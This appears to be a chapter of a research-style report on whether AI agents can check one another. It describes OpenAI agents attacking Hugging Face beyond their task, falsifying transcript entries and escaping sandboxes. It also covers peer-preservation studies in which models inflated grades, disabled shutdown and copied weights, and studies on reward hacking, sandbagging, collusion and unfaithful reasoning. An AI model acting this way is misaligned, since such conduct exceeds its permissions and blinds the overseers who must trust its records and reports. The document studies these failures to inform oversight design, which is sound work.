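### Agents that held back

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined in, though some only briefly. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

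A few agents held back. One recognised that another agent had uploaded malicious data to Hugging Face and decided to stay out. Another had a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It chose not to do either, but continued with the rest of the attack. A third considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked the other agents on the board for consent or a veto. One of them, apparently the agent that had found the credentials, vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and the third agent complied.

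The agents also checked one another in more routine ways, with messages such as HOLD, STOP and VETO. When a shared file disappeared and its owner didn't respond, one agent announced a countdown and replaced the file only after nobody objected. Another gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan. These checks mostly protected the joint project and did little to protect Hugging Face.

Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human. They found between three and six, but none of them did it. One agent reasoned that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Others saw no way to reach a person and didn't try to find a way. An agent that came across a private key posted a call for urgent containment on the message board instead of alerting a human.

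Drexler argues that people can prevent collusion partly because a few defectors are enough to ruin a plot. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 1 in 400 chance of alerting someone, there would have been a 95 per cent chance of at least one report, but there were none. However, these agents lacked the diversity that Drexler also asks for. About 95 per cent were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of the publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol. They had the same owner and similar tasks, and one OpenAI researcher said their training had included working with other agents. The incident is therefore strong evidence against relying on copies of one model to report each other, but much weaker evidence about agents built by competitors.

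### Four records of the same events

| Record | Who held it | What the agents could do to it | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | OpenAI | Falsify some new entries; no known case of changing old ones | OpenAI, and the investigators on its premises |
| Logs in each agent's container | The agent | Edit and delete them, without affecting the transcripts | The agent |
| Message board | OpenAI, on its software server | Add messages freely; no known deletion by 13 July | Every agent that found it, and later OpenAI and the investigators |
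| Hugging Face's log | Hugging Face | Unclear, though they had broken into some of its systems | Hugging Face |

Agents often edited the logs they found in their containers, the closed-off workspaces where they run. But most understood that these logs were only local copies and that a scorer would probably use something else.

Hugging Face's log was the only one of the four kept outside OpenAI's systems. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that automated monitoring detected the attack and that the company reconstructed it from more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. Its log covered what they did on its systems, but not their reasoning, which was in OpenAI's transcripts. OpenAI had the transcripts, but according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), it had missed or failed to act on several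 earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible for the attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. As with B and C in the opening example, each company had evidence that the other lacked, and they could combine it only by talking to each other.

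The message board worked much better for the agents. All of them could read the same messages there, and newcomers could catch up on earlier work. But any agent could post under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another, and some agents then began to sign important messages. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys for checking their signatures and had signed 429 messages, although at least one agent seems to have acted on a signature without checking it. This was a simple version of the protection that Simmons designed for seismic stations, but the agents used it to coordinate their attacks.

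The shared record helped the agents collude, much as published prices helped the Danish concrete firms. Outside checkers had no such record and could see the transcripts only if OpenAI let them.

### False entries in the transcripts

At least 20 per cent of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. An earlier count put the figure at about half, but it used looser criteria and included other ways of deceiving the scorer. In at least 96 of some 1,300 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, an agent made an entry show something other than what had happened. All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to recognise. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". Many agents also wanted to erase earlier entries, but the investigators found none that had done so.

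The true number of falsified transcripts is probably higher, because the search missed at least one case that the investigators knew about. A perfect forgery might also be undetectable. Wijk and colleagues reply that there is a large gap between these crude tests and tampering that leaves no trace, and that they would expect to have seen something in between. This argument is reasonable for the days they studied, but less reassuring about the following week, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems.

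Two things limited the damage. The agents had to prepare each forgery, and the transcript recorded the preparations, so a careful reader can tell where the entries become unreliable. The agents also left the record of their reasoning alone, apparently because they assumed that the scorer wouldn't read it. Much of what is known about their motives comes from that record, but agents trying to deceive human investigators might alter it too. In October 2026 METR argued that, as AI systems start to cover up misbehaviour, companies should protect their monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure.

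An append-only log outside OpenAI would have solved only part of the problem. If OpenAI's servers had sent another company a fingerprint of every new transcript entry, the fingerprints would no longer have matched after an agent erased an entry. The investigators could also have used them to check that OpenAI had provided every transcript. But a false entry would still have had a valid fingerprint, because it was falsified before the system recorded it. Signatures on a seismic station's data have the same limitation if someone has altered the sensor.

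### What the investigators could not see

The investigators' evidence had several gaps:

- **Lost activity.** Containers sometimes reset, which returned the agent to an earlier state and wiped the latest part of its transcript. Some transcripts also ended early. To test how much was missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and searched for their authors. They identified the likely author of 99 and the exact action behind 93, and concluded that they had a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.
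- **Missing times.** The transcripts did not show when individual actions took place. The investigators estimated this from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In tests, the typical error was about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours.
- **Other channels.** Agents also exchanged files and messages elsewhere, including through Hugging Face datasets. Wijk and colleagues think this was a small share of the total.
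- **A late copy of the board.** OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By the 19th, agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that ran it, so they could have changed old messages. The investigators consider this unlikely but can't rule it out.
- **An erased board.** Agents had already been using an earlier message board in June. On 6 July, while fixing a security problem, OpenAI replaced the server and erased that board. The investigators saw only one transcript from before then.

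The investigators' findings also depended on which transcripts OpenAI gave them. The company had planned a single two-day visit. It gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of intrusion, and which later turned out to contain only about 30 per cent of the agents' activity in the attack. When the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total, and gave them a much fuller set on the third visit. They discovered only then that agents had succeeded in falsifying entries, which was one of the most important findings in their report.

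### Who set the terms

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI had handled the incident. The investigators couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI says it has deactivated, encrypted and closed to research access. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI, mostly to have AI models read the transcripts.

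Critics objected that a report is not independent if its subject chooses the dates and questions and can edit the text. OpenAI could also refuse to invite the same investigators back, which gives them a reason to be tactful. Some critics want the law to guarantee outside investigators the kind of access that accident investigators have after a plane crash.

Wijk and colleagues concede part of this in the report. METR needs good relations with AI companies, and they knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from giving outsiders access. They admit that these considerations affected some drafting and redaction decisions. But they stand by their conclusions and state that OpenAI removed nothing important to them apart from the removals noted in the report. They also praise the company for being forthcoming and for setting a strong precedent.

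The report contains much that embarrasses OpenAI, so the company didn't use its power to suppress the main findings. The critics' objection to the dates is harder to answer. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and their break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure continued after 13 July. The break-in, which the investigation didn't cover, gave them their best chance to alter old records.

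In October, according to METR, OpenAI also let one METR employee and one Redwood employee spend three weeks testing its internal system for monitoring agents, and they found several new vulnerabilities. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and, ideally, to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or at least review the company's own findings.

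### A record that anyone could read

On 4 September 2026 four researchers published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. They and others in the Nightingale collective had found that agents were also using DSEwiki, a largely abandoned German website about programming that anyone can edit. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names over six weeks. Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026) explains that these agents were taking a test of web research. They shared answers and discussed ways around the restrictions on their internet access.

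Neither OpenAI nor the agents ran the website, so the researchers could study it without anyone's permission, and OpenAI couldn't edit what they wrote. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history. The day after they published, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour.

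Other people could also join the search. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers finding more sites within hours. Nolan's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026) reports that independent researchers had identified at least 12 by 9 September.

The wiki was a better record than the transcripts in one respect, since OpenAI couldn't withhold it. But it contained only what agents chose to post under made-up names, and none of their private reasoning. It wasn't safe from the agents either, because they discussed ways to attack the site and impersonate its moderators. Anyone could read the messages, but they accumulated for weeks before the researchers reported them. The site had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, so few people had reason to look. Certificate logs avoid this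 problem because monitors download every new entry.

### Legal duties to keep logs and report incidents

After the wiki report, Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the European Union, and whether this proved that mandatory rules were needed (Fortune, 2026). The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already impose some duties, but neither was written mainly for agents that misbehave inside a company's own tests.

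The AI Act's rules on logs apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These systems must record events automatically, and both the provider and the organisation using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Regulators can ask to see them. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most of these systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to December 2027 at the latest. The date makes little difference to a case like ExploitGym, because an internal hacking test is not on the list of high-risk uses.

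A separate part of the Act covers the most capable general-purpose models. Since August 2025 their developers have had to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, major disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property, and it is debatable whether the attack on Hugging Face qualifies. It is also unclear whether the duty covers a research model that OpenAI never released, though it more likely covers GPT-5.6 Sol. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models by demanding documents, obtaining access to a model and appointing independent experts to evaluate it.

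California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the law's definition concerns deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The falsified transcripts might meet this definition, but OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and that the forgeries were only small tests.

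The California law doesn't require companies to keep agents' transcripts. Both developers and members of the public can report incidents to the state, so researchers who find messages on a wiki can submit them. But the developers' reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, and from 2027 the public will get only anonymised summaries.

Neither law gives Hugging Face, a rival AI company or an independent researcher the right to read an agent's transcripts. The EU can send in experts it chooses, but they work for the Commission. If companies want their agents to check one another, they will have to negotiate access to each other's logs.

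## Whether AI models report and judge one another

A right to read a rival's logs would achieve little if the agents reading them covered for each other or missed evidence of misconduct. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents met on a message board, and none of them alerted a human to what the others were doing. Several experiments published that year tested more directly how AI models handle evidence against another AI.

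### Models that protect a peer

Potter and colleagues tested eight models in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. The models were Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash from Google, GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, and DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7 from Chinese companies. Each worked as an agent for a fictional company called OpenBrain. In one scenario, the model had to score 20 answers by a peer agent, and company policy was to shut down any agent that averaged below 80 per cent. The answers were bad enough that an honest score would lead to the peer's shutdown, and nobody told the model to protect the peer.

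The model had some history with its peer. The same team's follow-up study, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describes a memory file that summarised 47 rounds of games unrelated to the task, such as the prisoner's dilemma, that the two agents had supposedly played. Depending on the version, the file gave the peer a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

Six scenarios tested for four kinds of behaviour:

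| Behaviour | The model's task | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Inflating a grade | Grade the peer's answers or its financial results | How much more often the model inflated the grade than in a version that didn't mention shutdown |
| Disabling shutdown | Grade the peer, with access to a settings file | How often the model switched off the shutdown setting |
| Behaving differently when unobserved | Grade the peer and shut it down if it fails | How much more often the model failed to shut it down when told that nobody was watching |
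| Copying the peer's weights | Move or delete files on a server that is about to close | How often the weights ended up on another server |

All eight models protected their peers in some of these ways. They protected peers with a good history most, but also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026), an April article that covers seven of the eight, gives some of the highest rates. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted peer in 99.7 per cent of trials. Gemini 3 Pro showed all four behaviours and copied a peer's weights in up to 97 per cent of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused the task openly, called the shutdown unethical and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. An open refusal damages mutual checking much less than a secretly inflated score, because someone else can then do the scoring.

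A peer's presence also made some models more likely to protect themselves. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31 per cent of trials when it had information about a peer and in 1 per cent when it didn't. In a separate experiment, *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* found larger increases, from 1 to 43 per cent for GPT-4o and from 2 to 83 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. But at least one of its four models complied fully with the shutdown rules.

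The exact rates are less reliable than the general pattern. An outside paper, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, repeated parts of the study on five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and peer. It confirmed in most scenarios that models protect a trusted peer more than a distrusted one. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. The original team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, possibly because Google had updated the model.

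### Role-play, harm avoidance or loyalty

One objection is that the scenarios invite role-play. A model that reads about 47 friendly games and then learns that its partner faces deletion may just be continuing the story. Another is that models learn in training not to harm people and extend this to software. According to Kahn, Potter and colleagues list both as possible explanations, along with imitation of the training data and a real motive to preserve other models. Dawn Song, who led the research, replied that the researchers don't know the cause but that the practical consequences are the same regardless.

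Song also told Kahn that the prompts did not stress the importance of completing the task. Google DeepMind had traced much of the earlier evidence that models resist shutdown to prompts that did stress this. However, the standard instructions told the model that it needed no permission and must not stop before finishing. These instructions favour an honest evaluation as much as a dishonest one, but they encourage the model to act on its own.

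The follow-up study added controls for several of these possibilities. In some runs the researchers gave explicit orders, such as not to move any files between servers, and according to the study's full title, models resisted "in defiance of user instructions". Other versions named the model's real maker instead of OpenBrain, removed the instructions about working independently, or paired the model with a peer from another family. One replaced the weights with a customer database that the company no longer needed, to distinguish loyalty to a peer from a habit of saving any file that looks valuable.

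The team also ran the file scenarios in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, two tools that companies use to run real agents. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro had orders to move only files updated in 2025 or later. It changed the date on its peer's weights so that they qualified, copied them, and then told the user exactly what it had done and why. The set-up was still partly fake, and agents noticed 16 times that the weights file consisted almost entirely of zeros, though the researchers saw no major change in behaviour when they did.

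The best evidence against special loyalty among AIs comes from the outside replication, which replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models tested protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. This fits the idea that models are reluctant to seriously harm anyone they have worked with.

Song's reply is a fair answer for a company that wants to know whether one agent can safely grade another today, but for mutual checking among rivals, the cause of the leniency matters more. If models are lenient because the penalty is severe, they might be willing to impose a milder one, such as a month without trade, though these experiments did not test that. If they are lenient because of a friendly history with the other agent, a longer record could make checking worse, because an agent could build up goodwill through many small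 honest deals before breaking a rule. By default, both agents worked for the same company and were copies of the same model, so the main results may overstate how lenient competitors' agents would be.

### How many false alarms an AI auditor raises

An AI that is willing to report bad conduct must also be able to recognise it. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested several models on agent transcripts that human reviewers at METR had labelled. Some transcripts contained reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a better score. For example, OpenAI's o3 edited the function that graded its work so that every answer would pass. Others contained sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. METR produced most of these by telling a model to sabotage its task and then deleting mentions of those instructions from its reasoning.

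The best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80 per cent of the sandbagging when set to falsely flag 5 per cent of innocent transcripts. Two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts, although Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked.

Because most transcripts contain no sandbagging, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent can make most of the auditor's flags wrong. Suppose that agents produce a million transcripts and that 1 in 1,000 contains sandbagging. The auditor catches 800 of the 1,000 bad ones and wrongly flags 49,950 of the 999,000 good ones. Of the 50,750 transcripts it flags, fewer than 2 per cent are bad. If the other agents refused to trade with every agent that the auditor flagged, more than 98 per cent of those they punished would be innocent. For real cases to be as common as false alarms among the flagged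 transcripts, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08 per cent while the auditor still caught 800 bad ones.

A second auditor would help if it made different mistakes. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were fully independent, it would reduce the false alarms to about 2,500 and still confirm 640 of the bad transcripts, so about one flag in five would be right. Two copies of one model would probably misread many of the same transcripts, which is a reason to use auditors from competing companies.

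Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors are not yet suitable when nearly every case must be caught, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The claim about estimation seems right when misbehaviour is common. If 20 per cent of transcripts contained sandbagging, the auditor would flag 20 per cent of them, far more than the 5 per cent it would flag if none did. If only 1 in 1,000 contained sandbagging, it would flag 5.075 per cent, and a tiny error in the assumed false-alarm rate would hide the difference from 5 per cent.

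### AI readers in the OpenAI investigation

The investigators who studied the attack on Hugging Face had to rely on AI readers. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and 1.2 million fragments of files from the message board. By their last visit, they were allowed to process 400 million tokens a minute. They used $400,000 of computing, or about $300 per transcript, though some of that was spent on the message board.

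Hall and Thompson quote several of the investigators' warnings about this method. The investigators called their AI readers "often-unreliable", thought they had probably missed some errors, and expected the readers' biases to have influenced their own impressions. One reader, GPT-5.6 Sol, often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Copies of the same model had also used the message board. Wijk and colleagues also found that their system for sorting messages often confused attempts to trick the scorer with attempts to tamper with logs, so they merged the two categories in one chart.

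An AI reader that adopts the suspect's point of view is a particular problem here, because the agents had tried to make their cheating look legitimate to an imagined AI scorer, and the investigators then used AI to read the same transcripts. The investigators acknowledged that their method would not have protected them against readers that deliberately deceived them. Nothing suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol did so, and the report's most embarrassing findings came out anyway. But the peer-preservation results are a good reason not to use copies of a suspect as its main judges. Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether a model fairly judges other models from the same company.

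### Agents that know they are being watched

If agents behave better when they expect an audit, auditors might have fewer violations to catch. Riemer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Position*, a paper about collusion among AI agents, using two copies of a small DeepSeek model that set prices for competing firms. Each unit cost $1 to supply. The firms would charge about $1.47 under full competition and $1.93 if they acted as a monopoly.

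The researchers scored collusion by profit, with 0 for full competition and 1 for monopoly. Each firm would earn 22.30 per round under full competition and 33.75 under monopoly. With an ordinary instruction to maximise profit, the agents earned 27.36, a score of (27.36 − 22.30)/(33.75 − 22.30), or 0.44. The researchers then added a warning to the instructions. The scores are averages over 20 runs of 300 rounds, with 95 per cent margins of error.

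| Warning | Average price | Collusion score |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.67 | 0.44 ± 0.14 |
| Behaviour will be monitored | $1.62 | 0.28 ± 0.18 |
| Reasoning will be monitored | $1.72 | 0.44 ± 0.23 |
| Both will be monitored | $1.57 | 0.28 ± 0.15 |

The warning about behaviour reduced the score by more than a third, but the margins are so wide that the drop could be due to chance. The warning about reasoning had no visible effect on the score. In another version, in which the instructions hinted at collusion, it may have backfired, as the agents colluded significantly more when told that someone would monitor their thoughts. Their written reasoning looked much the same as before. Real penalties did little better than the warnings. When another copy of the model acted as a warden and fined the firms, the score was 0.39 ± 0.22.

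This was a very small model by 2026 standards, and the researchers found that instructions not to collude worked better on GPT-5.4. In the peer-preservation study, some models followed the shutdown rules more faithfully when they believed the company was watching. A record of only the conduct that agents expect others to see may therefore make them look more reliable than they are.

### Reasons that the transcript leaves out

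Riemer and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could detect collusion from the agents' written reasoning. They adjusted the model's internal activity directly, which moved its collusion score from 0.01 to 0.78. A model that read the reasoning put the chance of collusion at 32 to 34 per cent throughout, and seven judge models also failed to track the change. The test shows that an agent's written reasoning can fail to reflect its conduct, but not how often this happens in normal use, because the researchers altered the model artificially. The collusion was visible in the prices. In a real market, however, nobody knows exactly what the competitive price would be, so Riemer and colleagues want regulators to test agents in simulated markets before companies can use them to set prices.

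Some reasoning never appears in the transcript. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Even a complete, unaltered transcript can therefore omit the reasons for an act.

That matters little for a rule such as the limit of 100 rented computers, which checkers can enforce by counting, but it matters more when the same act can be honest or dishonest. For example, B's transcript may not show whether B stopped trading with E to punish a violation or to ruin a competitor.

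## A simulated town of AI agents with an honest or dishonest host

The cases so far differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of who holds the record. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, varied the record holder within a single simulated town of AI agents. In some runs one organisation kept the record for everyone, and in others three organisations each checked every entry for themselves.

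### The town

The town is a copy of Emergence World, a simulation by the company Emergence AI. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five versions of the original simulation for up to 15 days. Each had ten agents and the same written rules against theft, violence and arson, which nobody enforced. In one version, the agents were all copies of Anthropic's Claude, and they all survived without committing a crime. In another, ten copies of xAI's Grok turned violent and were all dead within four days.

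The original software is not public, so Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt a smaller version from the published prompts and logs. They used only Grok because it was the hardest case. Each of the ten agents takes one turn per game hour and chooses from 39 tools for actions such as moving, talking, voting and working. Agents earn credits by working and spend them to recharge their energy. An agent that stays at zero energy for ten hours dies. Four of the tools let agents commit crimes by punching, intimidating, stealing credits or setting fire to buildings.

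The researchers ran four studies with 79 main runs of two or three game days each, and registered the hypotheses and methods in advance. In every study, one agent called Anchor committed or attempted most of the crimes. Its profile has an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations.

### Signing, refusing and punishing

In the first three studies a single honest program, the engine, ran the town, and every agent trusted it.

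Study 1 included runs in which agents signed every action but nothing used the signatures. These runs averaged 8.7 crimes, compared with 12.3 in runs without signatures. The difference means little, because runs with identical rules ranged from 0 to 33 crimes. In other runs, a rule attached to the record blocked all four crime tools, and there were no crimes. Over the four studies, this rule blocked all 341 attempts in 18 runs.

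Refusal did not solve every problem. One town without crime still collapsed because its agents ran out of energy. In a run that allowed a limited number of each crime, agents used up the allowance for intimidation and moved on to punching.

Studies 2 and 3 tested punishment. Victims and witnesses could report a crime, and the engine penalised the offender if it upheld the report. In half of these runs, the engine upheld a report whenever it found the signed entry for the crime. The other half represented a town that relies on witnesses. In those runs, the engine upheld reports at random, with probabilities set to the rates at which police in New South Wales resolve such crimes, from 6.5 per cent for arson to 48.6 per cent for intimidation.

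In Study 2, agents had to walk to a police station to report a crime, and few did. Towns with penalties had more crime than towns without them. In Study 3, agents could report from anywhere, and the number of reports rose to about a third of the number of crimes.

| Study 3, five runs each | Witnesses | Signed record |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 154 | 118 |
| Reports upheld | 21 of 50 (42%) | 36 of 39 (92%) |
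| Penalties after which the same agent offended again | 18 of 21 | 31 of 36 |
| Crimes against agents that had reported one | 15 | 17 |

The gap between 92 and 42 per cent follows mostly from the rules of the experiment. The signed record would always confirm a report of a real crime, and the researchers set the witnesses' success rate in advance. The agents' responses are more informative. Half of the repeat offences came within about one game hour of the penalty. Anchor received 54 of the 57 penalties. In its written reasoning, Anchor treated being reported as more conflict rather than as a drawback.

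Hyland-Wood and colleagues attribute the lower crime total under the signed record to the other nine agents, whose crimes fell from 28 to 11. But subtracting those figures from the totals shows that Anchor's crimes also fell, from 126 to 107, which accounts for slightly more than half of the drop in the total. With five runs per condition, either drop could be due to chance. The prompts also differed. Agents in the signed-record runs read that a reported crime "is always proven", which may have influenced them more than the record did.

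### Why crime still paid

Hyland-Wood and colleagues estimate that an agent gained 80 points of Influence, which raised its pay, by intimidating another. A successful report cost it 210. With a third of crimes reported, the expected penalty was:

Signed record: 0.33 × 210 ≈ 69

Witnesses: 0.33 × 0.486 × 210 ≈ 34

Both are below 80, so offenders gained from intimidation. By the same figures, they would stop gaining once agents reported more than 38 per cent of crimes under the signed record, or 78 per cent with witnesses. Deterrence needs about half as much reporting when proof is certain, and reporting in the town was only slightly below the level needed. But offenders attacked the agents that reported them, which gave victims a reason to keep quiet.

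This calculation matters only for an agent that wants Influence. When the researchers switched off the effects of Influence in some runs of Study 2, crime did not clearly change. Anchor was following its profile, and the penalties did not change that profile.

Penalties may work better on agents instructed to make money. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), pairs of AI firms decided how much of two goods to produce. Without controls, the firms colluded severely in 50 per cent of 90 runs, mostly by dividing the market between them. A ban in their prompts made no reliable difference. A published scale of warnings, fines and suspensions, with every penalty entered in an append-only log, reduced severe collusion to 5.6 per cent of runs. Each firm also received a notice of its standing every round, so the reminders may explain part of the effect.

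Two other experiments give reasons to prefer prevention. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, set up a market of 18 self-interested agents and gradually added cheats. The honest agents scored highest (1,556) when a neutral mediator could carry out trades so that neither side could cheat. They scored 1,209 with no mechanism, 852 with a court that checked complaints against a public ledger, and 685 when agents could pay to punish each other. The court charged agents for complaints and fined them if their complaints failed, so they rarely used it. Ng and Shen ran each version only once, so the ranking is tentative. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that the option to punish slightly reduced what agents paid into a common fund. At some model sizes, agents that paid in more also drew more punishment.

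The mediator in Ng and Shen's market was part of the simulation and could not be dishonest. Study 4 dropped that assumption.

### A host that cheats

A random draw divided the ten agents among three organisations. Org A and Org B had three agents each, and Org C had four, including Anchor. Crime tools were forbidden, and agents could report any crime that still occurred.

In the central runs, Org C hosted the platform. It checked every action, kept the only log and judged every report. In the shared runs, each organisation checked the signed entries on its own computer, under two rules:

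- **Admission.** An action takes effect only if every organisation except the acting agent's own admits it.
- **Proof.** A report succeeds only if every organisation except the accused agent's own finds the crime in the record and confirms that it was admitted.

In half the runs of each kind, Org C cheated. The researchers scripted three forms of cheating, which ran together:

1. Org C skipped the check on its own agents.
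2. It deleted their crimes from its log.
3. Every four game hours, one of its agents accused a random agent of Org A or Org B of an intimidation that had not happened.

Suppose Anchor tries to punch an agent of Org A. On the central platform, a cheating Org C allows the punch and erases it from its log. When the victim complains, Org C dismisses the complaint because the log shows no punch. Later, one of Org C's agents falsely accuses the victim of intimidation, and Org C upholds the charge. In the shared runs, Org A and Org B both refuse the punch, so it never happens. The false charge fails because Org B looks for a record of the alleged crime and finds none.

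| Who checks the record | Org C | Crimes | Attempts refused | False reports upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Org C alone | Honest | 0 | 69 | None filed |
| Org C alone | Cheats | 71 | 6 | 55 of 55 |
| All three | Honest | 0 | 88 | None filed |
| All three | Cheats | 0 | 129 | 0 of 55 |

An honest central host did as well as the shared record. Under the cheating host, Anchor committed all 71 crimes, 39 of them against agents of its own organisation. The agents filed 42 complaints, including 15 from Org C's side, and the host upheld none.

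Complaints from the agents of Org A and Org B rose from 3 on the first day to 24 on the second, while the crimes against them rose from 11 to 21. Hyland-Wood and colleagues had expected these agents to give up reporting or to strike back. The agents hardly ever tried to retaliate, and no agent proposed expelling any of Org C's agents, although the town's rules allowed it. They may have been this patient partly because they were told throughout, in their prompts, that the record would prove any reported crime. This was false under the cheating host, but they had only two game days to notice.

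### How much follows from the design

The contrast in the table was almost guaranteed. A host scripted to let its own agents' crimes through will do so, and Org C can't give false answers about its own agents if the rule is never to ask it about them. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge this and treated these outcomes as checks that the experiment had worked. Both of their hypotheses, which were about how the agents would respond, failed. Study 4 is therefore best read as a demonstration that the software works as intended against one fixed set of cheats.

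The agents could not attack the record itself, because they could only use the town's tools. Real agents may have more options. OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights over the computers that ran their message board, and *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that agents may attack or take over the infrastructure meant to verify them. Two of the study's three researchers designed CoordX, the protocol behind the shared record, and all three designed its system of rules. They published their code and every run to limit the effect of this conflict of interest, but the protocol has not yet had an external security audit.

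A further difficulty is that the central and shared runs differ in three ways at once: who admits actions, who keeps the record and who judges reports. The rules make it possible to work out what would happen if only some of these changed:

- Suppose Org C still admits actions and judges reports, but everyone holds a copy of the log. Anchor's crimes still happen and Org C can still uphold false charges. The others can now prove both, but they need some other way to act on the proof.
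- Suppose Org A and Org B also take over judging reports against agents outside their own organisation. The false charges fail and Anchor receives penalties, but the crimes still happen.
- Suppose Org A and Org B can refuse actions, but Org C keeps the only log and judges reports. The crimes stop, but all 55 false charges succeed.

A shared record alone would not have prevented the crimes or the false convictions. It would have given the honest organisations evidence, but they also needed the power to refuse actions and decide cases. All the shared runs also relied on an honest engine, which carried out an action only after the other organisations had accepted it. But a company that owns its computers can act without submitting an entry to anyone.

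### If two organisations collude

Only one organisation cheated in Study 4. The outcome changes if Org B secretly helps Org C:

| Event | Only Org C is dishonest | Org B and Org C collude |
|---|---|---|
| Agent of Org C attempts a crime | Org A and Org B refuse it | Org A refuses it |
| False report against an agent of Org A | Fails, because Org B finds no entry | Succeeds |
| True report against an agent of Org C | Succeeds | Org B can make it fail |
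| Agent of Org A tries to work or recharge | Org C can block it | Either can block it |

One honest organisation is enough to stop a crime by another organisation's agent, however many others collude. But it can't protect its own agents from a false conviction, because the proof rule doesn't require its agreement to convict them. Org B and Org C only have to say that they found the crime. A stricter rule could require them to produce the entry with the accused agent's signature, which they could not forge without that agent's key.

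The last row is a weakness even when only one organisation is dishonest. In the study, Org C applied the rules honestly to the other organisations' agents. If it had refused all their actions, those agents could not have worked, and the engine's automatic recharges would have kept them alive only until their credits ran out. Org A and Org B could have repeated each check and seen that the rules allowed the action, but it still would not have taken effect.

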